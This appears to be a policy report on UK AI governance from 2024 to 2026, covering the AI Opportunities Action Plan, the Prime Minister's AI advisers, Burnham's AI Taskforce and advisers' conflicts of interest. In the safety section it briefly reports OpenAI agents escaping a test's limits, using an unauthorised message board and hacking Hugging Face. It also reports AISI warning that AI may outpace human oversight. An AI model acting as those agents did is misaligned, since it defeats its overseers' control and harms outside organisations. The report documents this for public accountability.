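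Clifford wrote in the plan that the uncertainty "has gone on too long". Nearly two years later it continues, and the government no longer supports the reform he wanted. Recommendation 13 has made more progress, although ministers only partly accepted it. It led to the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace where cultural institutions can license digitised works. Twelve institutions, including the National Archives and the Natural History Museum, had joined a pilot by January 2026. The Exchange had an easier start because the owners decide what to offer, as the musicians had asked.

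### How did the government get to 38 out of 50?

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) dashboard went online on 29 January 2026, with a progress rating for each recommendation. No 10's data science team built the dashboard, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* DSIT published its one-year report alongside it.

Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, wrote in her foreword that the government had met 38 of the 50 actions, "three-quarters of the Plan". The more exact claim in the introduction is that the government had met its own commitments on 38 of them, which it could do without carrying out the recommended action. On recommendation 38, for instance, DSIT could keep its promise to scope the options without buying AI tools any faster. On recommendation 43, DSIT had promised only to "procure smartly", a commitment that seems hard to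 break.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gave the government "a solid C" and pointed out that it had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. This assessment relies on the official ratings and does not test whether they are right. A full independent check would have to go back to Clifford's wording and establish whether what he wanted from each recommendation now exists.

Clifford had proposed annual reports from regulators in recommendation 28. The government agreed to ask for them, but took a year to do so. On 28 January, the day before the dashboard appeared, Kendall wrote to 19 regulators. She asked them to publish plans for AI innovation by May and then to report every year, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*.

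Other results are easier to believe. According to the report, AI now assists with a third of chest X-rays in the NHS, or 2.4 million scans. But the NHS fund behind this predated the plan, and Clifford had cited it as an example of what already worked.

### Energy, foreign ownership and risk

Besides copyright, critics objected to what the data centres would use, who would own them, and how little Clifford had written about danger. (Some also objected to an investor writing the plan at all, which is a question about conflicts of interest.)

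Clifford covered the environment briefly, in recommendation 5, which also dealt with security. The government set up an AI Energy Council of energy and AI industry leaders, chaired by two cabinet ministers. It also had a working group on sustainability, but the group included no environmental organisations and met only once between January 2025 and July 2026, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*. Over two years, 84 per cent of ministers' stakeholder meetings on data centres were with businesses or their trade associations, and none were with environmental organisations. The government had still not published a national assessment of the AI Growth Zones' environmental effects.

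Ministers reply that they can guide where data centres go and what they use. DSIT pointed to zones near low-carbon power, such as the small nuclear reactors planned for North Wales, and the 2026 covenant adds energy and water standards for developers who want the government's help. Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom*, argues that the covenant only "encourages" good behaviour and that most new capacity will bypass local planning.

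Spotlight on Corruption wants a pause on new data centres until there are strict rules. Stan (2026) reported in *Burnham won't pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed* that Burnham refused a pause in September 2026. Verdant had just estimated in a report that data centres would create only a quarter of the jobs projected by the trade association techUK.

Alexander found that American technology companies were taking over the British data centre industry. Clifford had openly accepted foreign investment, writing that Britain did not need to own all the computing power it used and that publicly controlled machines would almost certainly be the smallest part of the total. He cared about having data centres in the country, together with some British companies that others depended on. This is a reasonable position for a medium-sized economy, and Kendall similarly said Britain should not try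 to outrun the United States or China in building the biggest data centres. But a data centre in Britain still depends on its owner's plans, as Microsoft's withdrawal from Essex showed. The government's main answer is the Sovereign AI fund, whose £640 million is small compared with the tens of billions the government hopes private companies will invest.

Lawyers immediately noticed that the plan paid little attention to risk. Taylor Wessing (2025) judged it heavily weighted towards opportunity, and BCLP (2025) complained that the government had not made its intentions on regulation any clearer. Clifford did call for more support for AISI in recommendation 23, and he wanted any new law to protect the trust it had built with companies. His defenders could add that Kyle had asked him to cover the opportunities and had left the risks to legislation.

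That defence was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because the government has since carried out much of the growth plan without the law that was meant to go with it. In January 2025 DSIT was still promising to consult on the legislation that Kyle had said would come "shortly". AISI got £240 million in the Spending Review and had tested 30 frontier models by January 2026, but it still had no legal power over the companies.

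### An outsider's plan compared with a white paper

Governments usually announce a major policy in a white paper. Officials draft it, often after a public consultation, and other ministers have to agree to it before it is published. The Treasury will want to know what the policy costs. Disagreements are officially settled by publication, and readers see only the result.

Clifford could work much faster because he was giving advice and did not need anyone's agreement. He could also be blunter than a minister. In recommendation 28 he suggested that, if regulators remained too cautious, a central body might license trials of AI products, overriding the regulators' rules. A health or transport minister would have had good reason to remove that from a draft white paper.

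Publishing the advice and the response separately also made it easier to check what the government changed. The advice recommended a ten-year investment commitment, which the government replaced with a roadmap in its response. Had it published a white paper instead, it would have made that change in private.

Much of the hard work came after the announcement. Ministers endorsed the plan before they had a budget for it, and the government held no national consultation on the Growth Zones before or afterwards. Spotlight on Corruption notes that Germany, Canada and Ireland consulted the public on their data centre strategies and ended up with stronger environmental requirements.

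The government was consulting on copyright in the ordinary way, which gave opponents a chance to organise. But it had already named a preferred option, and it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which pointed in the same direction, while people were still sending in their views. A white paper published after the consultation could have taken the objections into account.

An outsider's plan also depends on the people who commissioned it. By the end of July 2026, Clifford and Kyle had left their posts and Burnham had broken up DSIT. The zones and the investment fund, which had money and staff, moved to the Cabinet Office. The copyright work had no money or staff, and three months later Dinenage was still trying to find out who in government was responsible for it.

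## What did the Prime Minister's AI adviser do from 2025?

Starmer wanted somebody close to him to keep departments working on the Action Plan, and he gave Clifford that job on the day the plan was published. Jade Leung replaced Clifford in August 2025 and stayed until the end of September 2026, so she advised Burnham as well. By the time she left, Burnham had brought AI policy into his own office, with a chair, a minister and permanent staff, so he had several other people to advise him.

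### Two sets of terms

The government announced each appointment in a notice of a few paragraphs. The table combines those notices with what ministers told Parliament about Clifford's terms.

| | Matt Clifford | Jade Leung |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Opportunities Adviser | AI adviser |
| In post | 13 January to end of July 2025 | 15 August 2025 to end of September 2026 |
| Agreed length | One year | Not given |
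| Mandate | Advise ministers on carrying out the Action Plan | Help unlock the benefits of "transformative AI" and prepare for its impacts |
| Reported to | The Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary | The same two; not given for the period after DSIT's abolition |
| Pay | None | Not given |
| Time | One day a week | Split between No 10 and AISI, in proportions not given |
| Team | A team across No 10 and DSIT, working with DSIT's AI Opportunities Unit | None named |
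| Other jobs | Chair of ARIA, besides private business interests | Chief technology officer of AISI |

The biggest practical difference between Clifford and Leung was how much time they had for the role. At one day a week, Clifford's six and a half months come to about 28 working days. If Leung divided her week evenly between her posts as adviser and chief technology officer, she had about 145 days in No 10 before subtracting holidays, roughly five times as many. When she left, the Cabinet Office described the posts as "full-time roles", which probably meant that together they filled her week.

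Leung presumably kept her AISI salary while she advised the Prime Minister. Whether she received anything extra is not public.

Her two jobs also gave her an unusual place in the hierarchy. As chief technology officer she worked under AISI's director, whose work fell within Ollie Ilott's responsibilities at DSIT, but as adviser she could go straight to the Technology Secretary or to Starmer. This was useful to AISI because one of its own senior staff was advising the person who could grant it more money or legal powers, but it also gave her a professional stake in some of the questions Starmer might ask her.

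AISI also lost part of her time that autumn, while it was changing directors. Transformer described the institute as going through a transition.

### Clifford, January to July 2025

*Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* lists four tasks for Clifford. He was to advise on policies to grow the AI industry and spread its products through the economy, on ways to attract talented people and entrepreneurs to Britain, and on strengthening Britain's "sovereign" capability. He was also to act as an ambassador for AI inside and outside government, including with the leading AI companies.

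The ambassador's role had to be "consonant with" the work of the Office for Investment, the government team that tries to attract large investors. Officials may have worried that two parts of the government would approach the same companies with different offers.

This was a lot of work for one day a week, and little public evidence shows how he divided his time. The best-documented event is the opening of formal bidding for AI Growth Zones at the end of April 2025, after more than 200 expressions of interest had come in. techUK's *Government opens formal bid process for AI Growth Zones* (2025) reports that Clifford and Feryal Clark, the AI minister, explained the next steps to prospective bidders at an event in London. Clifford had proposed the zones, but ministers were responsible for choosing the winners.

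The June 2025 Spending Review, which funded several of his recommendations, also took place during his term. With direct access to Starmer, he could have helped DSIT argue for that money, but no published record shows whether he did.

Later that month Clifford confirmed that he would leave at the end of July. Hersey (2025), in *UK prime minister's national AI blueprint advisor Matt Clifford steps down*, reported that he called his time in government a year-long "tour of duty" and, to end speculation about his reasons, said that a family member was ill. That year must have begun in July 2024, when he started work on the Action Plan. He would leave just over halfway through his year as adviser.

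When the adviser left, Culham was still the only AI Growth Zone. Most of the recommendations took longer than six months to carry out, so they passed to officials and any successor.

### Leung, August 2025 to September 2026

Leung had worked inside a leading AI laboratory, whereas Clifford had invested in technology companies. According to Markson, she was governance lead at OpenAI and left in 2023 for the new institute. He says she was its chief technology officer from the start, but AISI did not announce her in that role until May 2024. At the institute, she helped the government test what AI laboratories make.

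Even less is publicly recorded about her work as adviser than about Clifford's. In her first weeks she attended the hackathon that No 10's data scientists ran at Imperial College London. Most of what is known about her time after that comes from the announcement of her departure on 23 September 2026, which gives two rather different accounts of her work.

The Cabinet Office said she had played a leading role in establishing AISI and building up its research. It said that as adviser she had "helped shape" the government's approach to advanced AI and supported work on public services, national security and growth. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, went further in the same statement, crediting her with making AISI a world leader, securing a "landmark AI deal" with Ukraine, and setting up AI Growth Zones around the country. The first claim is mostly about her other job, and the other two are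 about her work as adviser.

#### The agreement with Ukraine

Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed the agreement in Kyiv on 24 August 2026, on Burnham's first foreign trip as Prime Minister. Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, according to the government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Developers can use the Labs to train AI models on images of objects such as tanks, drones and artillery, taken by thousands of battlefield cameras and infrared sensors. In return, Britain offered the help of its universities, researchers and technology companies.

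The government also announced pilot projects with three British start-ups: Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. One project turns buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that can detect people approaching a military base. Another is to explore low-power AI chips for drones and robots.

Ukraine's presidency called the document a joint declaration, a more modest term than "deal". The Next Web's *The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities* pointed out that neither side had published the text or explained what money, if any, was behind it. The document also had no timetable or milestones. The Next Web doubted that a declaration would change how slowly the Ministry of Defence buys from start-ups. The pilots partly address that doubt, since they involve named companies and at least one was close to use at a British site.

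Leung does not appear in the government's announcement, which quotes Burnham, Narayan and the Defence Secretary, Wes Streeting, but governments rarely name the people who prepare an agreement. The dates make it plausible that she had a part. Burnham had been in office for only about five weeks, so much of the work to arrange the data access and the pilots was probably done under Starmer, and Leung was one of the few people close to the Prime Minister who stayed through the change. Narayan's remark a month later is the only public evidence that she secured the agreement, and Narayan may have overstated her role when thanking a departing colleague.

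#### The AI Growth Zones

The dates also fit Narayan's second claim. There were five zones by January 2026, and the government had announced all except Culham after Leung became adviser. But Clifford had proposed the zones and helped to launch the competition for them, which DSIT ran. Narayan himself announced the fifth zone to Parliament, in *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone and AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Narayan, 2026).

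The zones moved from a competition to a list of places while Leung was in post, and many other people were working on them. As an adviser in No 10, she may well have settled disputes with the energy or planning departments and persuaded a company to commit to a site, though neither can be said with confidence.

### Did the job move from growth to preparation?

None of Clifford's four tasks concerned risk. Leung was also asked to "prepare for the impacts of transformative AI", a term researchers use for systems that would change the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Starmer's choice of a senior member of the institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, rather than another investor, suggests that somebody in No 10 took the new task seriously.

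The change in title is weaker evidence, because people were already calling Clifford the Prime Minister's adviser on AI before "Opportunities" was dropped from the title in August 2025.

In the same notice, the UK government tied Leung's work to economic growth and to Starmer's Plan for Change, the programme that Clifford had also been appointed to serve. The two achievements Narayan mentioned, the zones and the Ukraine agreement, would have fitted Clifford's job description better than Leung's. Clifford had recommended the zones. Narayan had described the Ukraine agreement as "AI sovereignty in practice", and one of Clifford's four tasks was to strengthen sovereign capability.

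The government made some preparations for the effects of AI during Leung's term. In the January 2026 statement on Lanarkshire, Narayan also announced an AI and the Future of Work programme and more training in AI skills. No public evidence links Leung to either.

Leung's role may have really shifted without much public evidence, because preparing for AI risks is less visible than building a data centre. Plans for responding to an AI-enabled attack on the power grid, or a warning to Starmer about what the next models might do, would stay secret for good reasons. The Cabinet Office did list national security among the fields Leung had supported. Her brief clearly widened on paper, and her background equipped her for the wider role, but the results ministers were willing to discuss still mostly concerned economic growth.

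### Burnham moves AI to the centre

Burnham reorganised the government within days of taking office in July 2026. *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 21 July that he had abolished DSIT and made Narayan the first AI minister to attend Cabinet. In January Narayan had been a parliamentary under-secretary, the lowest rank of minister. He was now a minister of state, one rank up. Ministers who attend Cabinet are not full members, but they can hear and join the discussion.

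The 2026 AI Taskforce followed on 24 July. It is meant to direct the government's AI strategy and see that departments carry it out, and it also leads on the use of AI across the public sector. According to *AI to power change at the heart of government*, it was modelled on the 2020 vaccine taskforce, as Hogarth's team had been in 2023. This time ministers said they wanted to copy "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister".

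Lord Vallance, the chair, was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and then a science minister under Starmer. The press release describes him as best known for leading the vaccine taskforce, although Kate Bingham chaired it. He knows the government far better than Clifford or Hogarth did when they started, but has less experience of the AI industry. On the same day, he also became chair of the Oxford to Cambridge Growth Corridor, a scheme to develop the area between the two cities. The government did not announce how many days he would give to each role.

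Narayan leads the Taskforce as minister and Ilott runs its staff, while Vallance deals with Burnham directly. The whole team is based with Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

Hogarth and Ilott had split the leadership of the Frontier AI Taskforce in a similar way, with Hogarth as outside chair and Ilott, a civil servant, as director. The important addition is the minister, Narayan, who can argue with the Chancellor in Cabinet and answer for decisions in the House of Commons, as Hogarth and Clifford could not. However, Vallance and Narayan may give Burnham different advice about the same team, and no published document explains what happens if they do.

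Responsibility for AISI moved to the same office, so its findings no longer have to pass through a separate department before they reach the Prime Minister. At the end of November, four months after Burnham had abolished DSIT, AISI's website still described AISI as part of that department. The website's statement in June that Hogarth was still chair may also have been out of date.

Responsibility for the AI Growth Zones is less clear. Burnham wants to give regions more control over their economies, and he moved local growth policy to No 10 North, another part of his new office. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* therefore describes the zones as caught between the ambitions to direct AI more strongly from the centre and to give local leaders more power. A mayor who would prefer to use a site's electricity for a factory could get different answers from No 10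 North and the Taskforce.

#### Pressure on safety

The Taskforce's announced remit was to transform public services and spread growth. Safety appeared mainly in the announcement's sentence about AISI. Within six weeks, Parliament was questioning Narayan almost entirely about safety.

In July several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped the limits of a test. They communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about it on 4 September, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether companies had to report such incidents, what confidence he had in their testing before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. (Her letter also raised Clifford's new job at Anthropic.)

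Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote on 16 September to ask about regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later. He denied having sent a letter on the subject to his Cabinet colleagues, and enclosed an article he had written for *The Times* as a statement of the government's approach. He told Byrne that the "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people, and that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He made no specific commitment, but the language was very different from that used in July.

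Members of Parliament could press for an answer because they were writing to a minister. They could not press Clifford or Leung in the same way, because both gave their advice in private and neither answered to Parliament for government policy.

### Leung's new jobs and the empty post

Narayan's reply to Byrne is dated the same day as the announcement that Leung was leaving. Leung gave up both her main jobs at the end of September because of personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the 2026 AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University.

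The second of these jobs puts someone from AISI alongside a team whose main purpose is growth. This may prove useful, since the people deciding how departments use AI will be able to ask her what could go wrong. The Cabinet Office did not publish her hours or whom she reports to.

The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser "in due course". Starmer had taken about two weeks to replace Clifford, but the government does not seem to have announced a successor to Leung by early December 2026, more than two months after Leung stepped down. In October, No 10 was recruiting for an AI post in its Policy Unit, which may be the same job under another description.

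| Post at the centre, early December 2026 | Holder | Reports to |
|---|---|---|
| Minister for AI, leading the 2026 AI Taskforce | Kanishka Narayan | Attends Cabinet |
| Chair of the Taskforce | Lord Vallance | The Prime Minister |
| Director general of the Taskforce | Ollie Ilott | The Cabinet Secretary and Narayan |
| Security adviser to the Taskforce; vice-chair of AISI | Jade Leung | Not given |
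| Directors of AISI | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | Within the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet; exact line not given |
| Prime Minister's AI adviser | No holder announced | Not given |

On an optimistic reading, Burnham no longer urgently needs an adviser, because the AI officials now work in his own office. When Clifford started, they were all in another department, and a prime minister needed someone to tell him what they were doing. But nearly everyone in the table has a programme to run or an institution to defend. An adviser with neither could tell him if the Taskforce was failing or AISI had overstated a danger.

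### The letters of November 2026

The last days of November gave an unusually clear view of how advice on AI reaches the Prime Minister without one.

On Saturday 28 November, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he pressed both on what their own research was showing, how worried they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days.

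AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on Sunday 29 November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair the select committees, and read out two passages from the letter. Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) includes a transcript.

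In the first passage, the directors told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not know how far this would go, or whether AI could eventually build better AI with no human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. In the second passage, they concluded that AI systems could, on the current course, advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they "remain highly uncertain".

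No 10 published the AI Security Institute's four-page letter (2026) that afternoon. Burnham's two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) followed that evening.

Burnham told the committee that his statement had come out of conversations with AISI, other leaders and the heads of the AI companies, some of whom thought that governments needed to intervene. He then set out four principles as the start of an international discussion:

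- People must be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, possibly by working inside the companies.
- AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on them during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Its ministers can settle disagreements between departments that an adviser in No 10 once had to smooth over.

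De Zoete, one of the people advising Burnham, had also advised Sunak on AI from inside No 10 in 2023 and 2024. Burnikell was one of the first officials in Hogarth's Taskforce. De Zoete's advice to Sunak remains private, but anyone could read his advice to Burnham a day after he sent it. That advice also carried more authority than any single adviser could have, because it had an institute with more than 100 technical staff behind it.

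The letter was written for publication and arrived one day before a major statement that it supported, so the directors very probably knew what it was for. Burnham had promised in September, while Leung was still his adviser, to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The letter may therefore have helped him explain the policy more than choose it. He told MPs that he had first taken considerable advice, which is not public, and that comments from several quarters had pointed to a change in the government's position.

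Byrne suggested another source for the principles when he told Burnham that they echoed a report his own committee had published about two weeks earlier. Byrne has an obvious interest in the comparison, but a prime minister preparing to face the committee chairs had good reason to read what they had just written.

The companies' part in the process deserves more suspicion. Burnham had to ask them because they know the most about their unreleased models, but they also want to sell products and influence the rules. At the hearing, Byrne complained that Anthropic had blacked out much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the laboratories would really accept the new principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken to them directly, including Anthropic, and that even they were becoming worried.

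AISI can check what companies tell the Prime Minister better than Clifford or Leung could have done alone, but it still has to ask those companies for access to their models.

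## How were conflicts of interest handled?

Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford both owned shares in AI companies when the government asked them to work on AI policy. Hogarth had to sell the shares that conflicted most directly with his job. Clifford kept nearly all of his, on condition that he stayed out of certain decisions. The subject came up again in September 2026, when Clifford took a job at Anthropic, one of the companies whose shares Hogarth had sold.

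### The two agreements

Each man agreed his conditions with DSIT's Permanent Secretary. The table compares the versions that DSIT published. Clifford's version dates from January 2025, when he became Starmer's adviser.

| | Ian Hogarth, chair of the Taskforce and AISI | Matt Clifford, AI Opportunities Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those directly within the scope of the Taskforce or AISI | Companies working mainly or significantly on AI products, models or safety tools, digital skills, or computing infrastructure |
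| Existing shares | Sold three holdings; no personal gain from a fourth; also sold Faculty | Kept, except Faculty; no change in their size without written permission |
| Sale price | The value in June 2023 | For Faculty, no more than the value when he signed |
| New investments | None directly related to the work | None in the companies covered |
| His own firm | Stayed at Plural, but took no part in buying or selling stakes in companies directly within scope | Stayed chief executive of Entrepreneur First, but took no part in its investment decisions |
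| Government purchasing | Stayed out of decisions about companies in which he had an interest | Stayed out of all purchasing decisions |
| Confidential information | Not to share it with outside interests | Not to share it with anyone he advised or coached |
| After leaving | No restriction in the published summary | Ten more weeks away from Entrepreneur First's investment decisions |

DSIT decided that four of Hogarth's investments fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, the AI safety company Conjecture and the security company Lakera. He sold all but his Stability AI shares, from which he arranged to receive no personal gain. DSIT does not explain that arrangement or why he kept the shares. Shares in private companies can be hard to sell because they have no public market and other shareholders may have to consent.

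Hogarth also sold his shares in Faculty, a British AI company, although DSIT had judged it out of scope. The sale was prudent, and DSIT had evidently drawn the scope too narrowly, since Faculty was a Taskforce partner organisation by late October 2023.

DSIT treated Hogarth's other holdings as unrelated to his work and did not name them. He said he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, so readers have to trust DSIT's judgement on most of them. His wife, who runs a carbon removal company, also had investments, and DSIT found that none were in scope.

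Clifford's register is much fuller. DSIT lists his investments in 44 companies, including Faculty, and six private funds. The companies include the military AI company Helsing, the San Francisco Compute Company, and some businesses with little connection to AI. The register also shows that he owned shares in Phasecraft, which Hogarth chairs, and had money in Plural Platform, apparently a fund run by Hogarth's firm. The chair and vice-chair of AISI's advisory board therefore had some investments in common, though this was not improper.

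The two men were probably treated differently because their jobs differed. Hogarth's team was to test the models of a few companies, and he could sell his stakes in those companies and still work as an investor. Clifford was advising on the whole industry, so to remove every conflict he would have had to sell most of his portfolio and leave the firm he had co-founded, for an unpaid job of one day a week.

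The conditions he accepted were still demanding. Clifford was chief executive of Entrepreneur First, which invests in new technology companies, but he could take no part in choosing them. The firm also could not invest in any AI company he had advised since his appointment. The Permanent Secretary could lift these restrictions for part of the industry, but only after confirming in writing that Clifford had no commercially valuable secrets about government policy on that part.

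### How a fixed price works

Hogarth's agreement set the sale price of his shares at their June 2023 value, whenever he sold them. To see why this matters, suppose an adviser owns 1 per cent of an AI company worth £100 million on the day of the appointment, so the stake is worth £1 million. The adviser sells it a year later. The table shows what the adviser would receive under three rules.

| Value of the company a year later | Sale at the current price | Price fixed at appointment | Price capped at appointment |
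|---|---|---|---|
| £300 million | £3 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| £100 million | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| £50 million | £500,000 | £1 million, if anyone will pay it | £500,000 |

If the company triples in value, an adviser whose shares were worth £1 million makes a £2 million profit from an ordinary sale. If the price was fixed at £1 million, the adviser makes no profit, even if their own policy caused the growth. The £2 million goes to the buyer instead. The buyer's identity therefore matters, because an adviser could do a friend or business partner a large favour this way. DSIT has not said who bought Hogarth's shares.

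Clifford's Faculty shares came under the third rule, since he could sell for "no more than" the earlier price. A cap prevents an adviser from profiting but leaves him exposed to a loss, so until the sale goes through he has a financial reason to avoid any policy that would hurt the company. For Clifford that period was short, as DSIT had recorded the sale by 24 February 2025, six weeks after he took up the post.

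The cap also depends on knowing what the shares were worth. If Faculty had not been valued in the previous 12 months, Clifford and the company were to set the price themselves after discussing it with DSIT. Clifford would then have helped set the price of shares he was selling, and a seller normally prefers a higher price.

None of this applied to the holdings Clifford kept. If he asked to sell any of them while he was adviser, the Permanent Secretary could refuse to let him profit from growth since his appointment, but he could keep that profit if he waited to sell until he had left. The agreement therefore relied mainly on recusal, which means staying out of a decision.

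Recusal works well for a contract but much less well for a strategy. If Faculty bids to supply software to a department, an investor in Faculty can withdraw and let other officials choose between the bids. But more public computing capacity, easier visas and a state investment fund could each help dozens of start-ups at once, including some of Clifford's, and his job was to advise on such policies. One condition required him to withdraw from any matter in which he had a financial interest. If he had followed it literally, he could hardly have discussed the Action Plan at all. The published conditions do not specify which matters DSIT thought he had to withdraw from.

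### Sixteen months without a register

None of these conditions were public when Hogarth and Clifford started work in 2023. The government had said that Hogarth would give up conflicting investments, but not which ones or on what terms.

In September 2023, Baroness Stowell, who chaired the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, wrote to ask what DSIT had done about Hogarth's conflicts of interest. Sarah Munby (2023), the Permanent Secretary, replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement, but that she would not publish it because it was commercially sensitive. She offered to meet Stowell instead. Munby added that they had been through his direct and indirect holdings in detail and "are putting in place" measures for each one, so at least some of those measures were not complete four months after his appointment.

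There was a reasonable case for secrecy while Hogarth was still selling, because a buyer who knows that the seller has no choice can offer less. But that reason ended when the sales were complete, and it never applied to the rules about purchasing decisions and confidential information.

DSIT published Clifford's register of interests a year later, after a freedom of information request. The request, received on 12 September 2024, concerned two Faculty shareholders who held posts in the department or its agencies, Clifford and the investor Saul Klein. DSIT's *Response* (2024) is dated 10 October, and the department put Clifford's interests on its website the same day, citing the wider public interest. It published Hogarth's on 18 October, 16 months after he became chair. By then Clifford had finished his term as lead reviewer of the Action Plan, but the plan had not yet been published.

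The requester had also asked how many potential conflicts officials had found in Clifford's work on the plan. DSIT answered that it had not counted them, but that the Permanent Secretary had agreed "comprehensive and robust" measures to deal with any that arose. It withheld the value of his shareholdings as personal data. Readers can therefore see that Clifford invested in a company but not how much, which makes it harder to judge how serious a potential conflict was.

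The department had a better answer by January 2025, when an MP asked about Clifford's financial interests three days after he became Starmer's adviser. Clark replied that the government's website already listed them, along with the measures Clifford had agreed to.

Journalists soon found a gap in the list. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that month that in June 2024, shortly before he began writing the Action Plan, Clifford had joined the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund that invested in AI businesses. Varun Chandra, by then Starmer's business adviser, had created the fund and reportedly still had an interest in it. Clifford had not declared the role publicly, though he may have told the Permanent Secretary in confidence, which is all the rules required. But DSIT updated the register in February, after the article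 appeared, and the fund is still not on it. It is unclear whether Clifford had left the board by then.

The government does not seem to have published comparable agreements for the others. Henry de Zoete has invested in more than a hundred start-ups, and Jade Leung used to work for OpenAI. Both may have needed few or no restrictions, but the public cannot check this.

### Should investors advise on their own industry?

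Critics complained that an adviser might use the post to make money, and that ministers were hearing too much from one kind of person. The agreements address only the first complaint, since ministers would have heard from the same kind of person even if every adviser had sold all their shares.

On 30 October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* presented an investigation by the campaign group The Citizens. The group argued from the backgrounds of the Taskforce's members that it risked undue influence from private interests. It was also concerned about their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often gives priority to the risk of catastrophe from AI. Members' backgrounds can show that a team leans one way, but The Citizens would have needed to identify a specific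 decision to show that private interests had changed it.

Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reported that Clifford had a financial interest in almost 500 technology firms. DSIT's register names fewer than 50, so most of the 500 were probably companies he part-owned only indirectly, for example through Entrepreneur First. His share in each would usually be tiny. But an investor with small stakes in hundreds of start-ups gains from whatever is good for start-ups in general, which was close to the subject of the Action Plan.

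Gina Neff, who directs a centre for technology and democracy at Cambridge, made the second complaint. She told Democracy for Sale that many people in civil society were frustrated by their lack of access to technology policymakers, and that the government should talk to a wider range of experts. The sources in the Action Plan's footnotes lean towards business, which partly supports her complaint. One of them, the Startup Coalition, receives funding from Google.

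One argument for the appointments is that DSIT had little expertise of its own in 2023. Most people who understood the newest models had learned about them by building or funding them, and start-ups commonly pay staff partly in shares. If the government had refused everyone with an interest, it would have had to depend on academics, some of whom also take money from AI companies, or on people whose knowledge was several years old in a fast-changing field.

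Hogarth's record is also evidence that investors don't always defend their investments. Two months before his appointment, while he owned shares in Anthropic, he called for governments to slow down the companies racing to build superintelligent AI, a policy unlikely to help Anthropic's sales.

Such a test is harder to find for Clifford, because most of his recommendations suited both the companies he had invested in and, in Starmer's view, the country's growth. But ministers, not Clifford, made the decisions. They had named their preferred option on copyright before his plan came out, and they weakened several of his other proposals.

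A balanced advisory group would have addressed Neff's complaint better than any rule on shareholdings. Hogarth had a mixed board, but Clifford was the sole named author of the Action Plan.

### Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

Clifford had chaired ARIA since July 2022 and remained its chair after he stopped advising Starmer in July 2025. His appointment as Anthropic's managing director of international affairs became public on 2 September 2026. He was to be in charge of the company's work with governments outside North America. According to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, he would report to the chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, whose policy team had about 70 people. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* reported that the job was full-time. He intended to stay on as chair of ARIA.

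The government had agreed to this. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, an ARIA spokesperson told the news site Sifted that the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had formally reviewed the arrangement and settled "robust mitigations". The department had taken over science and innovation from DSIT. Clifford was to withdraw from any ARIA business where a conflict could arise.

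ARIA was also an Anthropic customer, with a commercial licence for its products, and had licences with other AI providers too. Anthropic said Clifford had played no part in the commercial discussions between it and ARIA and could not see them. ARIA's executives handled them with outside lawyers, behind an "ethical wall", a barrier that keeps certain people in an organisation from seeing certain information. The executives, not the chair, also decided what ARIA bought and how much it spent on each programme, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*.

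The department that approved all this was only a few weeks old. On 22 July, Liam Byrne's Business and Trade Committee was still asking it for a list of its teams, ministers and policy areas, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). The department's officials may have had little time to get to know ARIA, though nobody has suggested that this affected the review.

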